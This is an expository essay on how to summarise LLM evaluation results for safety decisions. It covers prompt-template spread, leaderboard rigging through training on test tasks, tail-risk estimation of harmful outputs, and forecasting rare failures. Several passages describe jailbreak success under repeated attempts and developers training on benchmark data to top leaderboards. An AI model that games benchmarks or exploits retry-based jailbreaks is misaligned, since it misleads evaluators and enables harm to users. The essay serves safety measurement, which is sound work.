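Testing a model with several prompt wordings produces another set of results to combine. Evaluators often fix one prompt template, the text placed around every question, and report the average accuracy with it. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates the distribution of accuracy over 100 templates and uses its quantiles to represent different users' experiences. The median represents typical performance, the 95% quantile what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5% quantile the low end that an inexperienced user might face.

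Testing every template on every question would take 100 times as many runs as an ordinary evaluation. Their method, PromptEval, tests only a small, balanced selection of pairs of templates and questions. In its simplest form, it models the probability that template $i$ gives a correct answer to question $j$ as

$$P(Y_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}},$$

where $\theta_i$ describes how well the template works and $\beta_j$ how hard the question is. After fitting these numbers, PromptEval fills in the missing results with predicted probabilities, averages over questions for each template and takes quantiles of the 100 averages. On MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, it estimated the quantiles accurately with as many runs as two single-template evaluations, or 2% of the full grid.

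The statistical model is necessary because noise also spreads results out. If all 100 templates had a true accuracy of 70% and an evaluator tested each on its own random sample of 100 questions, the 5% and 95% quantiles of the observed accuracies would be about 62% and 78%, a spread that a reader could mistake for sensitivity to wording. The simple model assumes that a good template helps on every question, so it can miss wordings that cause errors only on particular questions.

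Later work has mostly reported averages and extremes rather than quantiles. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for Italian, gives each model's maximum and average performance over prompts, and a score that combines them. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tests 15 small open-weight models with five kinds of prompt and reports the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy. It excludes one kind, a change of format, from this difference because the change interfered with the grading software on one benchmark. Adding prompts can widen such a range but never narrow it, so ranges from four wordings and from 100 aren't comparable. A quantile becomes more stable as the number of wordings increases.

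Picking the best prompt has a similar problem, because the winner may have scored highest by chance. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) finds that the top-ranked prompt often changes when the evaluation is small. It proposes choosing the prompt with the highest lower confidence bound instead of the highest average, which made the choice more stable where results varied a lot.

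*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) rewords each question several times and combines the results for each question before averaging over questions. It recommends reporting three accuracies: the share of questions that a model answers correctly in every wording, the average over wordings, and the share that it answers correctly in at least one. The first can be lower than the accuracy of the worst template. Suppose a model answers only the first of two questions correctly with one template and only the second with another. Both templates have an accuracy of 50%, so every quantile over templates is 50%, but the model answers 0% of the questions correctly with both templates and 100% with at least one.

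In general, the average over questions of the worst result can't exceed the worst template's average:

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \min_i Y_{ij} \;\le\; \min_i \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} Y_{ij}.$$

The right-hand side suits a company that will use one fixed template for all requests, while the left-hand side is closer to the needs of a user who wants an answer that does not depend on how they phrase the question.

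### How many tasks it takes to top a leaderboard

The summary over tasks also affects how easily a developer can manipulate a leaderboard. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, treat tasks as voters and models as candidates, so that training a model on a task's test data resembles bribing a voter. For each model, they calculate the smallest number of tasks its developer would have to train it on to move it into first place. They assume that this training raises the model's score on each chosen task to 100% and leaves its other scores unchanged.

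If a benchmark ranks models by their mean score across tasks, a developer trying to catch the leader trains on the tasks with the most room for improvement until the gains add up to the total gap. If it ranks them by median, a gain counts only if it raises a task's score from below the highest rival median to at least that level. With nine tasks, for example, the developer needs five scores at or above that level.

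Whether the mean or the median is harder to manipulate depends on how far the model starts behind the leader. Suppose the leader scores 80 on all nine tasks, and training on a task raises a model's score on it to 100. A model that scores 70 on every task is 90 points behind in total and gains 30 points per task, so it can tie the leader's mean by training on three tasks but needs five to beat its median. A model that scores 40 on every task is 360 points behind and gains 60 per task, so it needs six tasks to tie the mean but only five to beat the median.

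Gordienko and colleagues applied this to 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, and to 4,507 models on the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark. They also tested the mean win rate and pairwise majority, under which the top model must do at least as well as each rival on at least half of the tasks. The table shows how many tasks the median model's developer would have to train on.

| Summary over tasks | MMLU, of 57 | BIG-Bench Hard, of 24 |
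|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

The median is harder to manipulate than the mean on MMLU and slightly easier on BIG-Bench Hard. On BIG-Bench Hard, the median can require at most 12 tasks, so at least half of the models must start with no task score as high as the best rival's median. For these models, the figure is little guide to how a serious contender would fare.

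Contenders are the greater concern because they need less manipulation to reach first place. On MMLU, 14% of models could reach it with at most five subjects under the mean, and 9% could under the median. These shares represent three and two of only 22 models, and their 95% intervals run from 0% to 32% and from 0% to 18%. On BIG-Bench Hard, the shares are 0.98% under the mean and 1.04% under the median. This evidence doesn't support choosing the median over the mean to protect against manipulation.

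The mean win rate is the hardest to manipulate for the typical model in both suites, but it can make a model's rank depend on which other models are included. Suppose model A beats model B on two of three tasks and has the higher win rate. Then two weaker models are added. Both lose to A and B on the first two tasks but finish between them on the third, where B is first and A is last. A now wins six comparisons and B wins seven, so B moves ahead although neither model's results have changed. HELM, a widely used collection of benchmarks, began with the mean win rate because its tasks use different metrics. Its 2025 version, HELM Capabilities, switched to the mean score, partly because of this dependence on other models and partly because small differences in score could change the win rate too much.

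### Ties between medians

Gordienko and colleagues cite Gera and colleagues (2025), who object that many models can share the same median, and Peyrard and colleagues (2021), who object that the median leaves out too much information. A model can improve on every task where it scores below its median without raising the median, as long as none of those scores passes it.

The SWE-bench-45 results of Zhang and colleagues show how often medians can tie. Each task has four pass/fail runs, so its average can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the median over the 45 tasks must be one of those five values. In 10 of the 16 pairings of model and harness, the agent failed more than half of the tasks on all four runs. All ten therefore have a median of zero, although their average success rates range from 10.6% to 36.1%.

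An interquartile mean of the 45 task averages would be above zero for all ten pairings. For the weakest pairing, however, it would depend on fewer than two tasks, because the agent solved only 13 tasks even once and the interquartile mean drops the top quarter of the task averages, or 11.25 tasks. If the evaluator instead pooled all 180 runs before trimming, as Agarwal and colleagues do, the interquartile mean would be zero for the five pairings with success rates of 25% or less.

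## Which summary a safety evaluation should report

For an agent that succeeds on a quarter of its runs, an interquartile mean of zero is correct but nearly useless. An evaluator can avoid such results by starting from the decision that the number will inform. Five questions come up often in safety evaluations, and they call for different summaries:

| Question | Summary | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
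| How much harm will the model do in total? | Mean | Whether the harm comes from many small cases or a few large ones |
| What will a typical user experience? | Median | Everything about the worse half |
| How often will harm exceed a limit? | Exceedance rate or quantile | How far beyond the limit it goes |
| How bad are the bad cases? | Expected shortfall with its quantile | Everything below the quantile |
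| Will repeated attempts on one prompt succeed? | Upper tail of failure probabilities over prompts | How often users send such prompts |

### Total harm and the typical user

If a model handles $n$ requests and the harms add up, the expected total harm is $n$ times the mean, whatever the shape of the distribution. The mean is unstable when a few runs account for most of it, which is the usual objection to reporting it. In that case, a few runs will also account for most of the harm after release, and the median would miss them. Instead of switching to the median, an evaluator can report an upper confidence limit for the mean, which requires a ceiling on the outcomes, and the share of the total that came from the worst few runs.

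The median suits questions about typical experience, but the evaluator has to decide whether the typical case is a run or a user. Model A gets a harm rating of 1 on 95% of runs and 100 on the rest, so its median per run is 1. A user who sends it 20 requests has a 64% chance of getting at least one run rated 100. The median such user gets one, for an average harm of 5.95 per request, which happens to equal the mean over all runs. An evaluator interested in users should therefore average each user's runs and then take the median over users.

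When both questions matter, a report can give both numbers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 4.6 does this for a survey of 16 employees, who estimated how much the model raised their productivity. *The Memo* (2026), a newsletter, quotes answers ranging from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%. At least half of the respondents estimated a gain of 100% or less. If these estimates are right and all 16 would produce equal amounts without the model, their combined output rises by 152%. In such a small group, a single answer can change the mean considerably. If only one person answered 700%, the other 15 answers average about 115%.

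In METR's (2026) survey of AI use, participants estimated a median change of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. The median describes a typical participant, but multiplying it by the number of participants does not give the total gain.

### Tolerance limits and ordinal ratings

Some decisions involve a limit, such as "at most 1 run in 1,000 may get a harm rating of 7 or more". The exceedance rate, the share of runs at or above that rating, can be compared directly with the limit. A quantile is more convenient if the share is fixed and the evaluator wants to know the corresponding harm rating.

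Severity ratings are often only ordinal, meaning that a 4 is worse than a 2 but may not be twice as bad. This is a problem for the mean and expected shortfall, but not for exceedance rates and quantiles, which need only the order.

In the SHARP study of social harm, the choice of scale determines which of two models appears safer. Abhishek and colleagues describe their risk scores as "ordinally meaningful", but their main statistic is an average over the worst 5% of prompts. On their logarithmic scale, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a lower average than Qwen3-235B, 3.868 against 3.895. On the original scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3-235B has the lower average, 0.967 against 0.971, even though both scales put individual answers in the same order. Both differences are small enough to be noise.

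An evaluator who needs a total from ordinal ratings has to give each level a weight, such as the estimated cost of an incident at that level. Those weights are a judgement, so the evaluator should report them and check whether the conclusion holds under other plausible weights.

High quantiles take many runs to estimate. Even a 95% upper confidence limit for the 99.9th percentile requires about 3,000 independent runs. An evaluator with fewer runs can report a lower quantile or use one of several methods that estimate rare failures indirectly.

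### At least one failure in many requests

For the most serious harms, a single failure may be too many. Let $p_i$ be the failure probability of the $i$-th prompt that users send, and suppose that each prompt is an independent random draw from the same population. Once the prompt is known, the run avoids failure with probability $1-p_i$. Before it is known, the chance is the average of this over all prompts, $E[1-p_i] = 1-p$, where $p$ is the mean failure probability. All $n$ runs avoid failure with probability $(1-p)^n$, so

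$$P(\text{at least one failure}) = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

The spread of the failure probabilities has no effect here. Suppose 99% of prompts fail with probability $10^{-6}$ and 1% fail with probability $10^{-2}$. The mean is

$$p = 0.99 \times 10^{-6} + 0.01 \times 10^{-2} \approx 1.01 \times 10^{-4},$$

and over 10,000 prompts the risk of at least one failure is about 64%. An evaluator who put the median, $10^{-6}$, in place of the mean would get 1%. Using the 99.5th percentile, $10^{-2}$, would give practically 100%.

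The expected number of failures in this example, $np$, is 1.01, but that does not make a failure nearly certain. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* equates an expected count of one with near-certainty in a footnote about a million daily requests that each fail with probability $10^{-6}$. The expected number is one failure a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%. The product $np$ approximates that chance well only when it is far below 1.

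The formula also assumes that failures are independent. If users copy prompts from one another, failures cluster. The expected number of failures stays the same, but the chance of no failures goes up.

### Repeated attempts on one prompt

Repeating a single prompt is the extreme case of such clustering. For a prompt with failure probability $p_i$, the chance of at least one failure in $k$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p_i)^k$. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) studies the average of this probability over prompts.

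In the example above, a user who picks one prompt at random and runs it 10,000 times has a 2% chance of seeing a failure, compared with 64% for a user who runs 10,000 randomly chosen prompts once each. The expected number of failures is 1.01 in both cases. When one prompt is repeated, nearly all of the expected failures come from the riskiest 1% of prompts, each of which would fail about 100 times. An attacker who finds one of these prompts is almost certain to succeed by running it 10,000 times.

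The average over prompts is closely related to an exceedance rate. Since $1-(1-p_i)^k$ is the integral of $k(1-t)^{k-1}$ from 0 to $p_i$,

$$E\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right] = \int_0^1 k(1-t)^{k-1}\,P(p_i > t)\,dt.$$

The weights $k(1-t)^{k-1}$ add up to 1, and the weighted average of the threshold $t$ is $1/(k+1)$. The result is therefore roughly the share of prompts whose failure probability is above $1/k$. An evaluator who reports it should always state $k$.

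In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues measured this share for 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak (text designed to get around a model's safety training). They first took each model's answer to each request under greedy sampling, which always picks the most likely next token, and then drew 10,000 random answers to each request.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
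|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With more samples, the share of requests that get harmful answers changes far more than the ranking of the models. The study points out only one reversal, in which Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first but to more after 1,000 samples.

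These shares are very sensitive to errors by the AI judge that classified the answers. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one on 63% of completely safe prompts. The same error rate would add only 0.01 percentage points to an average failure rate. Before publishing a share like 74%, an evaluator should check the flagged answers by hand, especially on prompts with only one or two of them.

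After many attempts, the prompts that still have not produced a jailbreak are those with the smallest probability $p_i$ of success per attempt. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of $p_i$ near zero behaves like $p_i^{b-1}$, the share of prompts without a success after $k$ attempts falls like $k^{-b}$, even though the chance of having no success falls exponentially for each prompt. With $b = 0.3$, ten times as many attempts would halve that share. They found this pattern in jailbreaking data on 159 prompts for several models. Llama 3 8B was an exception because every prompt succeeded within the attempts allowed, so it had no group of prompts with very low success probabilities.

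Drawing 10,000 answers per prompt is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They build a deliberately unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations, sample answers $x_j$ from that version, and correct for the change:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_j)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(x_j)}\,h(x_j),$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. An answer that the unsafe version gives 1,000 times as often as the original counts as one thousandth of a failure. They could estimate probabilities of around $10^{-4}$ with 500 samples, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. The estimates apply only to the exact wording tested. Ordinary rewording, with no attempt at an attack, could change a request's failure probability by several orders of magnitude.

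### Forecasting failures that a test is too small to contain

Importance sampling finds rare failures on the prompts in the test. After release, users may also send prompts that are riskier than any of those. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the failure probability of each prompt in a small test and use the highest values to predict the risk in a much larger deployment. They consider three measures of risk:

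- The worst-query risk is the highest failure probability among $n$ prompts, $\max_i p_i$.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a threshold.
- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each of the $n$ prompts runs once, $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$.

The worst-query risk matters when an attacker can retry the best prompt, and the aggregate risk matters for ordinary use. The aggregate risk, averaged over random sets of prompts, equals $1-(1-p)^n$.

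The method converts each failure probability to a score, $\psi_i = -\log(-\log p_i)$, which increases with $p_i$ and spreads out tiny probabilities. Extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples, suggests that for many distributions the share of prompts above a high score falls exponentially. The logarithm of that share is then a straight line,

$$\log P(\psi_i > \psi) \approx a\psi + b,$$

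with a negative slope $a$. Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to $1/n$ gives the score that one prompt in $n$ should exceed, $-(\log n + b)/a$, and they convert it back to a probability.

As a simplified two-point example of the extrapolation, suppose one test prompt in 100 has a failure probability above $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has a failure probability above $10^{-4}$. The exponent shrinks by a factor of 1.5, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The forecast is therefore 0.2% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

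Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. For each of 19 topics, they had a language model write 100,000 prompts. They took small subsets of 100 to 1,000 as the test and used up to 90,000 others to stand in for the deployment. To avoid sampling, they mostly calculated the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful answer. Their baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores in the test, which makes $-\log p_i$ log-normal, so it predicts the tail mainly from ordinary prompts. The average errors, in orders of magnitude, were:

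| Quantity forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, and 2.4 is a factor of 250. The line's forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If the average error covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average, so the forecast errors are skewed too. Of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

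Increasing the test from 100 prompts to 1,000 cut the line's average error for worst-query risk by 0.68 orders of magnitude, but cut the baseline's by only 0.08. For behaviour frequency, the baseline's error rose from 3.3 to 4.0. The extra prompts made its estimate of the middle of the distribution more precise but did not correct the shape of the tail.

The line underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for the log-normal baseline. In a safety decision, underestimating risk is usually more dangerous than overestimating it, so this comparison favours the line more strongly than the average errors do.

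The method also worked in two less artificial tests. When Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword indicating useful instructions, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt's failure probability would exceed one half. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, using 100,000 different sets of standing instructions. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the bad action had an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline.

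### When a forecast is too low

All of these tests drew the small and large sets of prompts from the same source, and all the prompts on a given topic came from a single instruction. Real requests are probably more varied. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to toxic prompts from real users and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

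Their analysis explains how the same method can forecast too high in one study and too low in another. Noise in the ten highest scores tends to push the forecast up, which may be why Jones and colleagues overestimated about two times in three. If the true tail bends away from the straight line, the forecast can be too high or too low. If the test misses a kind of prompt that is rare but common enough to appear after release, that pushes the forecast down, possibly by a lot.

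In the earlier example with two kinds of prompts, a test of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of containing none of the risky 1%. All its failure probabilities are then $10^{-6}$, and no method of extrapolation can recover the risky prompts' $10^{-2}$ from them. A low forecast is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the test covers the kinds of prompts that matter, though a high one is still a good reason to investigate a model.

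Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They fine-tune it so that a line through the highest test scores predicts the highest deployment scores. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments, and a gentler version of the fine-tuning reduced it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic user prompts. They acknowledge that training against a score can make it a worse measure of actual harm, and recommend checking the trained model with measurements not used in training.

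Comparing such estimates also requires a suitable error measure. Pinball loss can penalize underestimates more heavily than overestimates, but it then rewards forecasters for reporting a high quantile of their uncertainty instead of the probability itself. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) introduces a loss that penalizes underestimates more heavily, by an adjustable amount, but still rewards reporting the true probability. It also stays finite when a forecaster estimates zero, whereas log loss becomes infinite if the event then happens.

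### How bad the bad cases are

A failure probability counts all failures equally. To describe their severity, an evaluator can report expected shortfall together with the quantile where the worst share begins. Checking a forecast requires both numbers, and they are also easier to interpret together. Model A's worst tenth averages 50.5 with a 90th percentile of 1 because half of that tenth is harmless and the rest is extreme. If the average were the same but the 90th percentile were 45, the whole worst tenth would be bad.

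Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, investigated whether models with equal error rates can differ in severity. The study put 10,000 factual questions to 21 open-weight models, and AI judges rated each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (fabricated) in steps of 0.5. Wang then described each model's errors by a formula from seismology,

$$\log_{10} N(m) = a - bm,$$

where $N(m)$ is the number of errors with a severity of at least $m$. A smaller $b$ means a heavier tail. Of the 210 pairs of models, 85 had error rates within 5 percentage points of each other but separate 95% confidence intervals for $b$, according to ratings based on human judgement. The AI judges' ratings gave 31 such pairs.

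The main example is DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B. Both have an error rate of 58.6%, but $b$ is 0.655 for the first and 1.122 for the second. Under the formula, with each extra point of severity, the number of errors falls to 22% of its previous level for DeepSeek and 7.6% for Ministral. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the fitting procedure chooses a separate cut-off for each model and ignores errors below it. In the results from AI judges, which show a similar difference, the cut-off is 0.5 for DeepSeek and 2.5 for Ministral, so the two slopes describe different parts of the severity scale.

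The general finding does not depend on that pair. With the same cut-off for every model, the AI judges' ratings still separate 22 pairs at 1.5, 38 at 2.0 and 27 at 2.5, but only 2 at 3.0. However, the relationship between model size and tail heaviness reverses depending on how the cut-off is set. Larger models appear to have heavier tails when each model has its own cut-off (the rank correlation between size and $b$ is −0.56), but lighter tails when the cut-off is fixed at 1.5 (+0.84).

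Wang registered several criteria in advance and reports which ones failed. Errors on easy questions were supposed to predict the number of severe errors on hard ones, but the rank correlation was 0.44 instead of the required 0.75, and only 19% of predictions were within a factor of 1.5, against a target of 65%. The ranking of the models was also supposed to stay similar on a coarser scale, with a correlation above 0.85, but the correlation was only 0.43 with seven levels and 0.16 with five. A check that corrected for judges exaggerating severity narrowly failed, at 0.847.

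Because the scale is bounded, Wang uses "heavy-tailed" only for a decline slower than exponential across the eight ratings above zero. The top rating also covers every fabrication, whether harmless or disastrous.

Simple counts of errors at or above a given severity rating are stronger evidence here than the slope, and more useful for decisions. Mistral Medium 3 and Ministral-14B have similar error rates (58.5% and 59.3%) and similar slopes (0.97 and 0.99) with the same cut-off in the AI judges' ratings. But Mistral Medium 3 made 135 errors rated 2.5 or higher, and Ministral-14B made 231. The slope measures how quickly errors become rarer as severity rises above the cut-off, not how many there are. When Wang compared the counts, 76 pairs of models with similar error rates differed significantly in errors rated at least 2.5, after a correction for the number of tests.

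### Rankings that hold for many summaries

Sometimes an evaluator can rank two models without choosing a single summary. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) proposes doing this with stochastic dominance, an idea from economics. When higher ratings mean more harm, one model has first-order dominance over another if each of its quantiles is no higher than the other's. Its mean, exceedance rates and expected shortfalls are then no higher either. Dominance depends only on the order of the ratings, so it still holds if they are rescaled in a way that preserves that order.

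One model has second-order dominance over another if its expected shortfall $\mathrm{ES}_\beta$ is no higher than the other's for every worst share $\beta$ from 0 to 1. At $\beta = 1$, the expected shortfall is the mean. Second-order dominance is easier to meet than first-order dominance, and anyone who considers each step up the harm scale at least as bad as the step before it will prefer the dominant model.

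Model B, which gets a harm rating of 3 on every run, does not first-order dominate model A, because A has the lower median. B does second-order dominate A, because A's expected shortfall is never below 5.95, its value at $\beta = 1$, while B's is always 3. An evaluator who is averse to severe harm can therefore choose B without having to pick a tail level.

Exact dominance is rare in real data, so Nitsure and colleagues measure how far two models are from it. For first-order dominance, they square the differences between the quantiles and calculate what share of the total comes from quantiles where the supposedly dominant model is worse. By this measure B is very close to dominating A, with a violation of 0.8%, even though A is better at 95% of the quantile levels, because the gap of 97 at the top outweighs all the others once squared. The relaxed version gives a complete ranking, but it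 depends on the harm scale again and no longer guarantees that the summaries agree.

They applied the method to 12 models and 5,000 instructions, combining eight automatic quality measures into one number per answer. Flan-T5 came close to last in the dominance rankings but sixth by mean win rate, which ignores the size of each win or loss. This is a good argument against relying on win rates, but less clearly one for tail averages, because first-order and second-order rankings both put Flan-T5 near the bottom. The two also gave identical orders in the main toxicity comparison, which covered five other models. The combined number also replaces each quality measure with its rank among all answers, so an answer that is far worse than the rest scores only a little lower than one that is slightly worse.

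Later safety work has used the tail averages without the dominance tests. Abhishek and colleagues suggest setting a maximum expected shortfall, excluding every model above it, and grouping the rest into tiers when their confidence intervals overlap. With a limit of 4 on the logarithmic scale, five of their eleven models would qualify. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) sets a similar target for the responses of a deployed model. All three methods it compares kept the expected shortfall of human harm scores at the target on new data, but they needed different numbers of sampled responses.

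### Fixing the summary before the test

If neither model dominates, an evaluator can often find a summary that makes their preferred model look better. Of models A and B, for example, A has the better median but B has the better mean. Choosing the summary after seeing the results also produces false discoveries. An evaluator who compares two identical models on three independent summaries, testing each at the 5% level, has a 14% chance of finding at least one significant difference. Real summaries of the same runs are correlated, so the chance is lower, but it is usually still above 5%.

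Even careful reports can set a threshold for one summary and then emphasize another. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes a biology prediction task with eight attempts per model. The threshold applies to the mean score without outside tools, but the headline result is that Mythos 5 had the highest median. This does not appear to have changed the conclusion. The score is bounded, a plot shows all eight attempts, and the card says that every model from Claude Sonnet 4.6 onward exceeded the reference. With skewed outcomes, however, switching from the mean to the median could change whether a model passes.

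A plan written before the test should therefore name the summary and its level, the order of aggregation, the weights for ordinal ratings, how to treat refusals and failed runs, and the number of attempts per prompt. It should also fix any cut-off, because Wang's results show that a cut-off chosen by an automatic procedure can reverse a trend. Evaluators can report other summaries afterwards if they label them as unplanned.

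### A sample report

Suppose a team tests an assistant before release. Its plan uses four ratings, with weights based on the cost of handling an incident: none (0), minor (1), serious (10) and severe (100). The team draws 3,000 requests at random from a trial with real users and runs each one once. The ratings are none for 2,700, minor for 240, serious for 54 and severe for 6. In a separate test, the team runs 200 requests that the assistant should refuse 500 times each. The report could then contain this table:

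| Decision | Summary fixed in advance | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for handling incidents | Mean harm per request | 0.46 | 0 to 1.05 |
| Describe a typical request | Median harm | 0 | 0 to 0 |
| At most 3% serious or severe | Share rated serious or severe | 2.0% | 1.5% to 2.6% |
| Prepare for bad cases | Expected shortfall, worst 1% (99th percentile: 10) | 28 | 17 to 49 |
| No severe failure in the first 1,000 requests | Chance of at least one | 86% | 52% to 99% |
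| Resist persistent misuse | Share of prompts with a failure in 500 attempts | 12% | 8% to 17% |

The notes below the table would explain the calculations. The mean is $(240 \times 1 + 54 \times 10 + 6 \times 100)/3{,}000$, and the six severe cases contribute 43% of the total. The interval for the mean is an empirical Bernstein interval, which relies on the ceiling of 100. The usual normal interval, 0.29 to 0.63, would be too optimistic with so few severe cases. The expected shortfall averages the worst 30 requests, of which 6 are severe and 24 serious. The chance of at least one severe failure in 1,000 requests is $1-(1-0.002)^{1000}$, which assumes that future requests resemble those in the trial.

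The assistant meets the 3% limit, since the whole interval is below it, but fails the requirement for the first 1,000 requests. The team should not average these two results into an overall score, but it can budget 460 units for incidents per 1,000 requests, with a reserve up to 1,050. If a severe incident cost 1,000 units instead of 100, the mean would rise to 2.26, but the result for the limit on serious and severe cases would not change.

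In the misuse test, 24 of the 200 prompts failed at least once. The worst prompt failed in 31 of 500 runs. Because the team picked it for its high count, the report also includes 500 new runs of that prompt, 25 of which failed. The team publishes all the ratings with the plan so readers who disagree with the weights can recalculate the mean.
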